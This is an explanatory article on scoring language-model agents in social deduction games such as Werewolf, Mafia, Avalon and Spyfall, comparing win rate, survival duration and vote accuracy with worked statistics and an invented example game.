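# Win rate, survival and vote accuracy as measures of LLM agents in social deduction games

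## What are social deduction games, and what are they meant to show about a language model?

In a social deduction game, players with secret roles on opposing teams talk and vote, and one team tries to find out who belongs to the other. Typically, a small team that knows its own members has to lie to stay hidden inside a larger team, which knows almost nothing and has to work out who is lying. The best-known of these games is Mafia, also called Werewolf, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 while he was a psychology student at Moscow State University. Board games such as Avalon and Spyfall and video games such as Among Us are variations on the same idea.

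In recent years, researchers have also had large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games, and have used the results to judge each model's social reasoning. Games are attractive partly because they are easy to score, since the rules determine who won. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) point out in *SocialGym* that most social interactions have no objectively right outcome to compare a model with. Questionnaires about who knows what in a story do have right answers, but they cannot test a long exchange with someone who responds. Evaluators often have a second LLM grade live conversations, but such graders have known biases, for instance towards wordier answers.

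When Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models compete at games, Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, described it as a test of communication, negotiation and coping with ambiguity, the "soft skills" that AI assistants will need. Kelly also said the game lets researchers study manipulation without real-world harm, because a model on the village team has to detect it and a model on the werewolf team has to produce it. Kelly assumes, without testing it in the announcement, that skill in the game carries over to the workplace.

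### The rules of Werewolf

Werewolf has many versions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for eight players. A software moderator secretly makes two players werewolves and the other six the village, which consists of one Seer, one Doctor and four Villagers. The two werewolves know each other, and each of the other players knows only their own role.

Play alternates between night and day. At night the players with special roles act in a fixed order:

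1. The Doctor chooses one player to protect. The Doctor may not choose themselves, and may not choose the same player two nights running.
2. The Seer chooses one player and learns that player's role.
3. The werewolves choose a victim. They vote one after the other, and the second sees the first's vote. If they disagree, nobody dies.

The victim leaves the game unless the Doctor chose to protect that player. In the morning the moderator announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors then speak in turn, for at most two rounds, and vote one at a time on whom to exile. The player with the most votes leaves, even without an outright majority, and the moderator reveals that role too. If the vote is tied, nobody leaves. The village wins when it has exiled both werewolves. The werewolves win as soon as they are as numerous as the remaining village players, because the village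 can no longer outvote them.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adopted the limits on the Doctor to break up a routine that had given the village an advantage, in which the Seer came forward at once and the Doctor guarded the Seer every night. Under the stricter rules, the Seer becomes the obvious next victim by speaking up, but may die without sharing what they know by staying quiet. Claiming to be the Seer also proves nothing, since a werewolf can make the same claim.

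### Avalon and Spyfall

*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tests LLMs on Avalon, a game in which good players face a smaller number of evil ones over as many as five missions. For each mission, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes openly on it. If the team is approved, its members secretly choose to pass or sabotage the mission, and one sabotage is usually enough to make it fail. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin can still win the game for evil by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows from the start who is evil. Merlin therefore has to guide the other good players discreetly.

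In Spyfall, every player except the spy learns a secret location, and the players question one another about it. The spy wins by guessing the location or if the others convict an innocent player. The others win by convicting the spy or if the spy guesses wrong. *Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) replaced the original's real-time play with turns so that slow models would not be at a disadvantage, and gave the spy the win if the turns ran out.

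### How a language model takes a seat

An LLM reads and writes text, so a program must connect it to the game. In Game Arena, that program sends the model a prompt at every decision. The prompt contains the rules, the agent's role and objective, the current state of the game (including anything that only this role may know), a log of all the events the agent has witnessed, its own earlier reasoning, and the current task, such as choosing a player to investigate. The model replies with private reasoning, which no other player sees and which researchers keep for analysis, and an action, which can be a message to the group, a vote or the use of a night power. The program lists who may see each event, so a Villager's prompt never includes the werewolves' night-time votes. If a model keeps sending replies that the program cannot read, the agent forfeits its turn.

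An agent here is one player in one game. The same model can control several players, each with its own prompt. Wibowo and colleagues, for example, ran all four non-spies on one model but treated them as independent.

The program around the model can affect how well an agent plays. In 2023, models could take in much less text at once, so Light and colleagues had the model summarise the game after each round and choose its next move from the summary and the latest discussion. They also used a separate LLM to turn its free-form answers into legal moves. Such an agent may trust the wrong player only because its summary left out a clue.

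The objective in the prompt also matters. Game Arena tells each agent to put its team's victory ahead of its own survival because, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain, a Villager may have to sacrifice themselves to expose a werewolf. An agent that follows this instruction will sometimes get itself killed on purpose.

### What "social reasoning" lumps together

Researchers divide the skills in these games differently. Light and colleagues name deduction, coordination with teammates (which includes persuading them) and deception. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists five skills: inferring roles, judging strategy, reasoning about deception, speaking persuasively and weighing the risks of alternative actions. Judging strategy and weighing alternatives are both forms of choosing well, which leaves four abilities worth distinguishing.

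Inferring roles means working out who is on which team from claims, votes and deaths. This ability gives the genre its name. In Werewolf it is mostly the village's task, though the werewolves also need to guess who the Seer is.

Deceiving means creating or protecting a false belief in other players. Werewolves do this throughout the game, but honest teams have secrets too, such as what Merlin knows in Avalon. *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game* (2024) describes SpyGame, a relative of Spyfall in which each citizen has to say enough to convince fellow citizens that they share the secret, but not so much that the spy can guess it.

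Persuading means getting others to act on a claim, whether or not it is true. A Seer who has found a werewolf already knows that player's role but may still fail to convince anyone. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), which studies a simplified game called Mini-Mafia, scores disclosure separately from deception and detection, and measures it by having the tested model play the detective.

The last ability is choosing a good action based on one's beliefs. An agent can correctly identify a werewolf and still announce it a day too early, protect the wrong teammate, or waste its vote on a player nobody else will vote to eliminate.

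A model can be good at some of these and bad at others. He and colleagues rated ten models separately for each team in The Resistance, the game from which Avalon derives, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a higher number means more expected wins. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten on the Resistance team, at 1296, but only middling as a Spy, at 1076. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, was also middling as a Spy, at 1050, but had the lowest rating of the ten, 603, on the Resistance team, which has to find the Spies. These ratings do not isolate deception or detection, since winning in either role also takes some persuasion and judgement, and a single model filled every seat on a team. They still make it hard to believe that social reasoning is a single ability.

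### The three usual scores

Most evaluations report one or more of three measures. Win rate is the share of an agent's games that its team won. Survival duration is the number of rounds an agent lasts before it is eliminated or the game ends. Deductive accuracy is how well an agent's votes or stated guesses match the hidden roles. Vote accuracy is the form of deductive accuracy that uses only votes, measured as the share of votes that name a real opponent.

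Win rate is the most common measure. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, found that a wide range of studies use it as a primary measure, but thought it far from sufficient by itself. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) describes earlier work on Werewolf and Avalon as judging agents mainly by game-level results such as wins and losses.

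Song and colleagues argue that win rate, survival and vote accuracy all fail to isolate how an individual played. A player can decide badly and still win because of strong teammates. A werewolf can survive by echoing the villagers while doing little for the werewolf team. A player may also vote against their own belief to mislead the others, so a vote for the wrong person doesn't always come from a wrong inference. Song and colleagues propose comparing models with skilled human players instead.

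*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), which uses nine-player Werewolf, calls the final win rate a high-variance signal because a teammate's mistake can undo a good decision and an opponent's can rescue a poor one. *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game* reports SpyGame results only for the spy, who plays more or less alone, because the influence of fellow citizens made one citizen's performance too hard to measure. It tests the spy against both strong and weak groups of citizens.

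Researchers agree less about what to do instead. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tracked survival and voting scores over 31,472 games of Werewolf and judged them too uninformative, and sometimes misleading, to be the main measures of a model's performance. They still base their leaderboard on wins and losses, which they analyse role by role.

### An invented game

This invented game follows the Game Arena rules. A and B are the werewolves, C is the Seer, D is the Doctor, and E, F, G and H are Villagers.

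On night 1 D protects H. C investigates A and learns that A is a werewolf. The werewolves kill E.

On day 1, A, B, C and H vote for G, while D, F and G vote for B. The village exiles G by four votes to three and then learns that G was a Villager. C already knew that A was a werewolf, but said nothing and voted with the majority to stay hidden.

On night 2 the werewolves kill F, the sharpest arguer in the group. D protects C. C investigates B and learns that B is the other werewolf.

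Five players are left on day 2, and two of them are werewolves, so one more mistaken exile would lose the village the game. C comes forward as the Seer and reveals both findings. B, C, D and H vote for A, and A votes for C. B is the other werewolf and votes against A to look innocent. A leaves the game, and the moderator confirms that A was a werewolf.

On night 3 B kills C. D protected C the night before and may not do so again.

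That leaves B, D and H on day 3, and B wins if D or H is exiled. B votes for H, but D and H both vote for B, so the village wins.

| Player | Role | Day 1 vote | Day 2 vote | Day 3 vote | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Werewolf | G | C | – | Exiled on day 2 |
| B | Werewolf | G | A | H | Exiled on day 3 |
| C | Seer | G | A | – | Killed on night 3 |
| D | Doctor | B | A | B | Alive at the end |
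| E | Villager | – | – | – | Killed on night 1 |
| F | Villager | B | – | – | Killed on night 2 |
| G | Villager | B | – | – | Exiled on day 1 |
| H | Villager | G | A | B | Alive at the end |

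## What do a team's win and a player's survival say about that player?

In Werewolf, all members of a team win or lose together. The village won the invented game, so C, D, E, F, G and H each get a win, including E, whom the werewolves killed before anyone had spoken. A model's win rate is an average over many such team results, so it depends on how well the model played, its teammates, its opponents, the rules, the roles it drew and luck.

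### Teammates and opponents

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, had eight models play Werewolf in six arrangements of roles, with 20 games for each. The village team had a Seer, four Villagers and a Witch, who can save one player and poison another. The village won between 55% and 90% of its games, depending on which model held which role. Within each arrangement, though, all six village players had the same win rate, because they won and lost together. A 90% win rate therefore cannot show whether all six played well or whether the Seer and the Witch made up for four poor Villagers.

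Opponents matter just as much. In two of the six arrangements, the accuracy figures for each role imply that the same two models, from Zhipu and ByteDance, were the werewolves. They won 9 of 20 games when OpenAI's two models were the Seer and the Witch, but only 4 of 20 when models from Anthropic and DeepSeek had those roles. Luck could account for the five-game gap, but someone who saw only the first result would judge the two werewolves quite differently from someone who saw only the second.

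The spy in SpyGame has no teammates, which makes the effect of opponents easier to see. *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game* had four models from 2023 each play the spy 21 times against strong citizens, run on GPT-4, and 21 times against weak ones, run on Llama 2. Models that old are useful here only for showing how the measures behave. GPT-3.5 won 33% of its games against strong citizens and 71% against weak ones. Weak opponents can also hide a difference between models. GPT-4 won 81% and Gemini 57% against strong citizens, but both won 90% against weak ones.

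A more recent test supports the same conclusion. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, ran thousands of Mafia games among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the mafia instead, the citizens' win rate fell by 22 percentage points. They ran only 30 such games, so the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 42 points.

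Sometimes opponents lose for reasons that have little to do with social reasoning. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 that included a six-player version of Mafia. Of the 882 Mafia games in the final stage, 444 contained at least one error, usually an invalid move and sometimes an attempt to protect a player who was already dead. The organisers concluded that the rankings partly reflected which agents could get through games in which others made such errors, and that a few error-prone models had skewed the results. Software faults can also distort results, so *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* records truncated prompts and failures under heavy load, which can look like bad strategy.

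### The rules

Teams of equally able players would not necessarily win equally often. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats of Werewolf under pseudonyms, with 500 games under each of four sets of rules. Because the same model played every seat, any change in the village's win rate had to come from the rules or from chance.

| Rule set | What it changed | Village win rate |
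|---|---|---|
| Standard | Starting point: the Doctor may protect anyone on any night, and a tied vote removes one of the tied players at random | 73.4% |
| No self-protection | The Doctor may not choose themselves | 72.4% |
| Fixed order | Players speak and vote in a fixed order, and a tied vote removes nobody | 60.6% |
| Balanced | The order rotates, and the Doctor may not protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% |

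Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the fall of 16.7 points from the first rule set to the last is far too large to be due to chance, and the players' skill did not change. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that another model might produce different figures, but the comparison between rule sets should still be informative.

The test cannot show which rule had the largest effect, because the last two sets each changed more than one rule. The largest drop, 11.8 points, came in the second-to-last set, with the fixed order and the new rule on ties. A tied vote now lets a day pass without an exile, which probably hurts the village, although the werewolves also lose a kill whenever they disagree at night. Only the last set included the rule that stops the Doctor from guarding a self-declared Seer every night, and its further drop of 3.9 points is small enough to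 be chance.

The way players talk can affect who wins even more than the voting rules do. Huang and Xiao compared games in which everyone wrote a statement at the same time with games in which nobody could speak, using the same role assignments in both. With 46 players, five of them mafia, the citizens won 70% of the games with simultaneous statements and 29% of the silent games. In most of the set-ups they tried, much of the benefit of talking disappeared when players spoke one after another.

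The number of players on each team also sets a baseline win rate, which mathematicians have calculated for games in which the day's vote removes someone at random. With 16 players, three of them mafia, the mafia win 57.6% of these games under Huang and Xiao's rules. A mafia team that won 55% would be doing slightly worse than expected against citizens who voted at random. The length of the game also matters, because a small advantage in each vote adds up over many votes. The same advantage raises the citizens' win rate about 1.6 times as much in a game with 100 players and seven mafia as in one with 16 players and three mafia.

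### The role a model draws

If one team wins more often than the other, a model's win rate depends on how often it landed on that team. Suppose two equally good models play under Game Arena's balanced rules, where the village wins 56.7% of games and the werewolves 43.3%. One model happens to draw werewolf in 40% of its games and the other in 20%. Their expected win rates are:

- First model: 0.60 × 56.7% + 0.40 × 43.3% = 51.3%
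- Second model: 0.80 × 56.7% + 0.20 × 43.3% = 54.0%

The second model looks 2.7 points better only because it was on the village team more often. Under the standard rules, where the village wins 73.4% of games, the same team assignments would give the two models expected win rates of 54.7% and 64.0%, a difference of more than nine points.

The share of games in which a model plays werewolf varies less by chance as the number of games grows. With two werewolves among eight players and roles drawn at random, a model is a werewolf in a quarter of its games on average. Over 20 games, about one model in ten would be a werewolf at least eight times. Over 1,000 games, the share would rarely fall outside 22% to 28%, and variation within that range would change the win rate by less than half a percentage point under the balanced rules. Evaluators can also remove this variation by assigning each role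 to every model equally often.

Even with balanced draws, the average is hard to interpret, because the gap between roles can be much larger than the gap between models. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), the werewolves won notably more often than the village whichever model and prompting method the agents used, the reverse of what happened in Game Arena's self-play. *CaM-Wolf* attributes this mainly to the agents' difficulty reasoning from incomplete information. One team in the *MINDGAMES* competition reported that its agent won 88% to 96% of its games as mafia but at first only 16% as a villager, which it later raised to 60%. An average over both roles would have hidden the agent's early weakness as a villager. Some evaluators therefore use ratings that correct for roles, which a later section explains.

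### Chance and the number of games

Luck also directly affects each game. If the werewolves choose their victim at random and the Doctor chooses whom to protect at random, the Seer dies on the first night in one game out of seven. The village then loses its best source of information before the first discussion.

Over many games such accidents even out, but it takes more games than one might expect. Suppose model X truly wins three percentage points more often than model Y, and both win about half their games. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference between models that are in fact equal. The standard formula for the number of games each model must play is

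n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single game that a model wins half the time, and the 2 is there because both models' win rates are uncertain. The last number is the difference to be detected, squared, so larger differences need far fewer games. A ten-point difference takes about 390 games per model.

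*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for evaluating language models, recommends this kind of calculation for deciding whether an evaluation can test a given hypothesis. Most published studies of social deduction games are far too small to detect a difference of three points. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025), for example, used 30 games for each combination of strategies. He, Huang and colleagues also ran games with random roles, in which each model played 72 times. The table uses the same formula in reverse to show roughly how large a true difference must be for each study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

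| Study | Games behind each win rate | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game* | 21 | 43 points |
| *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* | 30 | 36 points |
| *MINDGAMES* (minimum per agent) | 50 | 28 points |
| He, Huang and colleagues (random roles) | 72 | 23 points |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues (test of the rules) | 500 | 9 points |

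He, Zhou and Sap analysed 270 games of Werewolf in *SocialGym*, but those games were spread over seven models. In the games with random roles, the best model won 57% and the worst 40%, a gap too small for the study to detect reliably. The gaps between the other models were even smaller. Small studies can still detect very large differences. In SpyGame, GPT-4 won 17 of its 21 games against strong citizens and GPT-3.5 won 7, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck.

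Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had enough data to see how a ranking changes with the number of games. They counted how often each of eight models did better than each of the others, and looked for loops, in which model X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. The full set of 31,472 games contained no loops, but random samples of 1,000 games from it contained about two on average. These loops were probably noise, but someone who had stopped at 1,000 games might have concluded that some models have a special advantage over certain rivals.

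An evaluation needs fewer games if it changes one player and keeps the rest of the line-up fixed, as a later section discusses.

### Why the longest survivor may not be the best player

Survival duration is measured separately for each player, so it seems to avoid the main problem with win rate, which is that teammates share the same result. But it also depends on how long the game lasts, and a good player may lower their own score by ending the game early.

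A game of SpyGame lasts at most nine turns. From the second turn on, the spy privately guesses the secret location and rates its certainty out of ten. Once the rating reaches nine, the program announces the guess and ends the game, and the spy wins if the guess is right.

As the spy against strong citizens, Llama 2 survived longest, with every game running the full 9 rounds. It was never certain enough of the location to guess it, so each game ended in a final vote. Llama 2 won 52% of these votes because the citizens picked one of their own. GPT-4 lasted only 5.80 rounds on average but won 81% of its games, mostly by working out the location and announcing it. A ranking by survival would put Llama 2 first, although it never guessed the location, which is the spy's task.

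With 21 games each, luck would produce a difference in wins at least this large between these two models about one time in ten. But the measures conflict regardless of that difference, because a correct guess always cuts the spy's survival short. Short games don't indicate skill either. GPT-3.5 had the shortest games, at 3.71 rounds, and won least often, because it tended to announce wrong guesses.

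The same thing happens in Werewolf. Under Game Arena's rules, the werewolves win fastest if they kill a village player on each of the first two nights and the village exiles an innocent player on each of the first two days. The game then ends on day 2 with two werewolves and two village players left. Each werewolf has played perfectly and survived two rounds, whereas B, in the invented game, lasted until day 3 and lost.

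He, Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with human players. Werewolf teams that included a human won 8 of 10 games, compared with 9 of 20 in the corresponding games between models alone. Yet models from every company survived for fewer rounds on average in the games with a human. Ten games are too few to show how much better the human werewolves were, but when a team wins quickly, every player has a shorter survival time.

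### Why good players may die first

A werewolf who wants to win should kill the players most likely to expose the werewolves. If the werewolves choose well, the village's best players will often die first.

There is good evidence that LLM agents do something like this. In Huang and Xiao's games, citizens who had voted for a member of the mafia were more likely to die that night than those who had not. Their risk was 1.1 to 3.3 times as high, depending on the condition, and the difference was statistically clear in 30 of the 31 conditions. This doesn't prove that the votes were the reason, since a perceptive player may attract attention in other ways. But the pattern was strongest in games without talking, where the mafia had almost no information except the voting record.

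Announcing a special role was even more dangerous. Some games included a detective, who, like the Seer, learns one player's true role each night. When detectives revealed themselves, the mafia killed them the following night 40 times out of 46. This may help explain why the citizens' win rate was only slightly higher with a detective (65%) than without one (61%), a difference that could be due to chance.

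The agents in these games could write notes for themselves after each game and read them before the next. In the games with simultaneous statements, the share of notes containing the lesson that analysts get killed rose from 28% to 73% over many games. An agent that acts on this lesson may survive longer by keeping its suspicions to itself, but its team then can't use them.

Werewolves can also get rid of a perceptive player during the day. *DSGBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers several strategy games, gives an example in which a werewolf called Jacob comes under suspicion for sounding defensive. Jacob privately reasons that voting out one of the accusers would disrupt the "vocal leadership" forming against the werewolves. Leah, another player who had pointed out Jacob's defensiveness, also leaves the game.

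Players who attract attention risk being voted out even when they have found nothing. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) studied 21 games of Mafia in which one LLM played with humans over a group chat, and found that the group disproportionately voted out the most talkative players. When players speak in turn, survival also depends on the luck of the seating. Huang and Xiao found that the first player to speak on a given day was 1.66 times as likely to be voted out as a player in an average position, and this player was usually an innocent citizen.

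All this favours the kind of werewolf that Song and colleagues describe, which only echoes the villagers and so gives them little to react to. Such a werewolf survives partly through skill, since blending in is part of its job, and partly because it does very little, and counting the rounds it survives cannot distinguish between these reasons.

Keeping a low profile does not always hurt the team. He, Huang and colleagues used a questionnaire to place models on a scale from persuasive to compliant (inclined to go along with others). In the games with random roles, the models nearer the compliant end survived slightly longer, for 3.10 to 3.24 rounds compared with 2.94 to 3.15 for the others, and also won more often. But the differences in survival were a fraction of a round, and the differences in wins were too small for 72 games per model to establish. The result is a reason not to dismiss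 survival altogether, but it hardly justifies using survival as a stand-in for skill.

### The survival of key roles

Survival rate can be refined by counting only the players whose roles matter most, as *DSGBench* did with its "key role survival rate". *WereWolf-Plus* (2025), which builds on *DSGBench*, combines the share of key roles that survive to the end with a score for how well the agent used its special powers, and treats the result as a measure of the agent's teamwork.

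Measuring how often key roles survive makes some sense, because a Seer must be alive to investigate another player each night. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that key-role survival was close to 0.5 for most of the models they tested, even though the models' win rates differed clearly, so it is of little use for ranking them.

They also objected that the score treats a player's death as a failure, when the team's best move sometimes gets a key player killed. A Seer who has identified both werewolves may do more good by telling everyone and dying that night than by staying hidden for two more rounds. The Seer who hides would get the higher survival score, but it is odd to call that player the better collaborator.

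### Scoring the invented game

The table below applies both measures to the invented game. A round counts as survived if the player was still in the game at that day's vote.

| Player | Role | Team result | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Werewolf | Lost | 2 |
| B | Werewolf | Lost | 3 |
| C | Seer | Won | 2 |
| D | Doctor | Won | 3 |
| E | Villager | Won | 0 |
| F | Villager | Won | 1 |
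| G | Villager | Won | 1 |
| H | Villager | Won | 3 |

H has the best possible result on both measures, but H's vote on day 1 was a serious mistake. If H had voted for B instead of G, the village would have exiled a werewolf that day. H played well later, but only after C had told everyone who the werewolves were.

F voted for a werewolf on day 1, and the werewolves killed F for arguing well. F's win counts the same as E's, although E never took part in a discussion. F survived two fewer rounds than either H or B, and B was on the losing team.

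C's announcement on day 2 decided the game, but it also made C the obvious next victim. So C scores lower on survival than H, who mainly had to believe what C said.

One game isn't enough to judge a model. Over a thousand games, an agent that reasoned like F would probably win more often than one that voted as H did on day 1, and win rate would eventually reflect part of that difference. Survival duration might not, because the werewolves would have the same reason to kill a player like F in every game.

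### The case for scoring outcomes

Given all these problems, it may seem strange that win rate is still the most common measure. There are good reasons for it.

Outcomes are objective, since anyone with the log of a game can check who won without relying on a human or LLM judge. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that outcome scores also tend to stay useful as models improve. A game gets harder as the other players get better, while a fixed set of questions stops being useful once every model can answer them.

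Winning is also the agent's goal. Game Arena prompts each agent to put its team's victory first. If evaluators scored the agent on how long it survived, they would penalize it for following instructions. The same could happen with any measure that differs from the stated goal, including vote accuracy.

Finally, a win draws on every skill, including ones that nobody has thought to measure. An agent that is excellent at spotting liars but bad at everything else will usually lose, and arguably it should get a low score. Eckhaus and colleagues relied on this when they built an agent that decides for itself when to speak in a group chat. They had no data marking the right moment to send a message, so they used winning as a proxy for successful communication. Their agent won about as often as the human players did. This is weak evidence of good timing, because there were only 21 games and each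 had six or more other players who also affected the result.

Attempts to get more information from the final result have not helped much so far. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also recorded how quickly each team won and by how much, but these figures hardly varied between models.

The case for judging models by outcomes is strongest when the goal is to choose a model for a team and there are thousands of games, with varied teammates and opponents and a correction for roles. A finer measure that consistently favoured models that lose such games would be hard to defend. The case is much weaker when a study has only 20 or 30 games, or when researchers want to know what a particular model is good at. A model that often loses as the Seer may be investigating the wrong players, revealing its findings too late or failing to convince anyone, and its win rate would not show which.

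## What does voting for the right player show, and what does it miss?

A win belongs to the whole team, but each vote belongs to one player. Researchers who want to judge that player therefore often turn to vote accuracy:

vote accuracy = votes for a living opponent ÷ all votes cast

Vote accuracy, like the winner of a game, can be read directly from the log, but it is harder to interpret. A player can vote for a werewolf without having deduced anything, and one who has identified the werewolves may have good reasons to vote for somebody else.

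### The formulas and their history

Researchers were interested in votes before they scored LLM agents on them. *Werewolf Among Us* (2022) is a dataset of videos of people playing social deduction games. It labels the persuasion strategy in each remark and records the voting outcomes. The dataset had too few games to train a deep neural network to deduce those outcomes.

*Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) reports an early test of whether models vote correctly, using 300 recorded games between people. The researchers put each model in the position of a villager at the first vote of every day and asked it to name the most likely werewolf and identify the players with special roles. Humans identified werewolves most accurately, followed by a module the researchers had trained for the game. GPT models that reasoned directly from the prompt did worse, and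 their accuracy mostly fell from one day to the next, even though villagers have more evidence later in the game. The comparison with humans assumes that human villagers voted for the player they thought most likely to be a werewolf.

*DSGBench* introduced two scores that later evaluations of Werewolf have reused:

- identification precision = correct identifications of a role ÷ all attempts to identify a role
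- voting success score = successful votes at critical moments ÷ all votes at critical moments

An agent that guesses 20 roles and gets 13 right has an identification precision of 65%. *WereWolf-Plus* keeps both formulas. Its agents guess the surviving players' identities before voting, so an agent's vote can differ from its guess.

The voting success score is vaguer. *DSGBench* gives examples of successful votes, such as one that leads to an opponent's elimination or saves an ally, but no rule for deciding which moments are critical, so two evaluators could pick different votes from the same log. If they counted only votes that removed an opponent as critical, every critical vote would be a success and every agent would score 100%. An elimination also takes several votes, so the score partly depends on what the other players did. *WereWolf-Plus* interprets it as the share of successful collective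 votes against werewolves and uses it to measure cooperation.

Both scores also depend on how well the opponents lie. In the 12-player games of *WereWolf-Plus*, ByteDance's model Doubao had an identification precision of 0.89 against GPT-4o-mini but only 0.46 against DeepSeek-V3. Its voting success score fell from 0.91 to 0.37. *WereWolf-Plus* suggests that DeepSeek-V3 was better at deceiving, which is the most likely explanation, though with only ten games per set-up, some of the difference may be luck. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also names the opposing model.

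### What a random voter would score

A vote accuracy of 40% may be good or bad, depending on how many of the possible targets were werewolves. If *n* players are alive and *w* of them are werewolves, a village player who votes at random for someone else names a werewolf with probability

chance rate = w ÷ (n − 1).

In the eight-player game described earlier, the chance rate changes as players leave:

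| Players alive | Werewolves alive | Chance rate for a village player |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 29% |
| 7 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% |

A random vote becomes more likely to hit a werewolf as village players die, and less likely when a werewolf leaves. An agent whose team keeps exiling innocent players therefore faces easier votes later. If an evaluator averages all the agent's votes without correcting for this, the team's mistakes raise the agent's measured accuracy.

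The remedy is to work out the chance rate for every vote the agent actually cast, take the average, and compare it with the agent's accuracy. One common way to put different situations on the same scale is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate),

which is 0 for a player who does no better than chance and 1 for a player who is always right.

He and colleagues compared 2,082 day votes from the 270 Werewolf games in SocialGym with chance. These games have six players, two of them werewolves, so a villager voting at random starts with a 40% chance of picking a werewolf if nobody dies on the first night. A single model plays every seat on a team. The table shows how often each model voted for a living werewolf when it played the village, and how often it voted for its own partner when it played the werewolves.

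| Model | Village votes | For a werewolf | Chance rate | Day 1 | Day 2 | Werewolves' votes for their partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 151 | 77% | 39% | 73% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 149 | 76% | 41% | 72% | 85% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 149 | 67% | 42% | 67% | 68% | 8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 147 | 65% | 41% | 60% | 74% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 137 | 63% | 40% | 59% | 74% | 9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 160 | 59% | 40% | 55% | 62% | 13% |
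| Gemma3-4B | 137 | 36% | 42% | 42% | 16% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 119 | 37% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 120 | 35% | 43% | 38% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 125 | 16% | 43% | 20% | 5% | 36% |

Gemma3-12B's raw vote accuracy of 59% is about three-quarters of GPT-5-mini's 77%. After correcting for chance, the figures are 32% and 62%, so Gemma3-12B closed about half as much of the gap between guessing and perfect voting as GPT-5-mini did.

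The four smallest models, Gemma3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, had no reliable advantage over chance. Qwen3-1.7B did far worse than a random voter. That may be partly because He and colleagues counted votes for dead players as wrong, while their random voter chose only among the living. The werewolves may also have talked Qwen3-1.7B into voting for innocent players, which couldn't happen to a random voter.

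The statistical test behind these judgements treats every vote as a separate piece of evidence, but GPT-5-mini's 151 village votes come from only 27 games, and in each of them it controlled the whole village. If four copies of a model all follow the same accusation, their votes add little more information than one vote would. GPT-5-mini's lead of 38 points over chance would still be statistically significant with a much smaller effective sample, but Gemma3-12B's lead of 19 points is less secure.

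### Where a correct vote comes from

A Seer who has investigated a werewolf can vote for that player without deducing anything. The village votes in the table include the Seer's, so they mix private knowledge with inference. They also include the votes of players who simply believed the Seer.

To see how much this mattered, He and colleagues replayed the games with the same models, seats and roles but no discussion. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the accuracy of the other village players fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would have given (41%). This is unsurprising on the first day, because an ordinary villager in a silent game knows only who has died.

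Removing the discussion also took away the agents' chance to reason in writing before voting, so He and colleagues ran a third version in which each agent wrote private reasoning instead of speaking. The werewolves won 56% of the games with discussion, 73% of the silent games and 69% of those with private reasoning. Discussion therefore helped the village mainly through what other players said.

Judging what other players say takes some skill, since a werewolf can also claim to be the Seer. But a vote doesn't show whether the voter weighed two competing claims or followed the last speaker. When one player identifies a werewolf and three others copy the accusation, all four get the same vote accuracy score for that vote.

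Giving a model credit for correct votes can be misleading, as results from a game called Insider show. Five players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them, the Insider, already knows. Everyone loses if nobody finds the word, so the Insider has to steer the group to it without being obvious. Afterwards the others try to vote for the Insider, and a random vote is right 25% of the time. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, the worst voter in Werewolf, was right 75% of the time, while GPT-5-mini was right 27% of the time.

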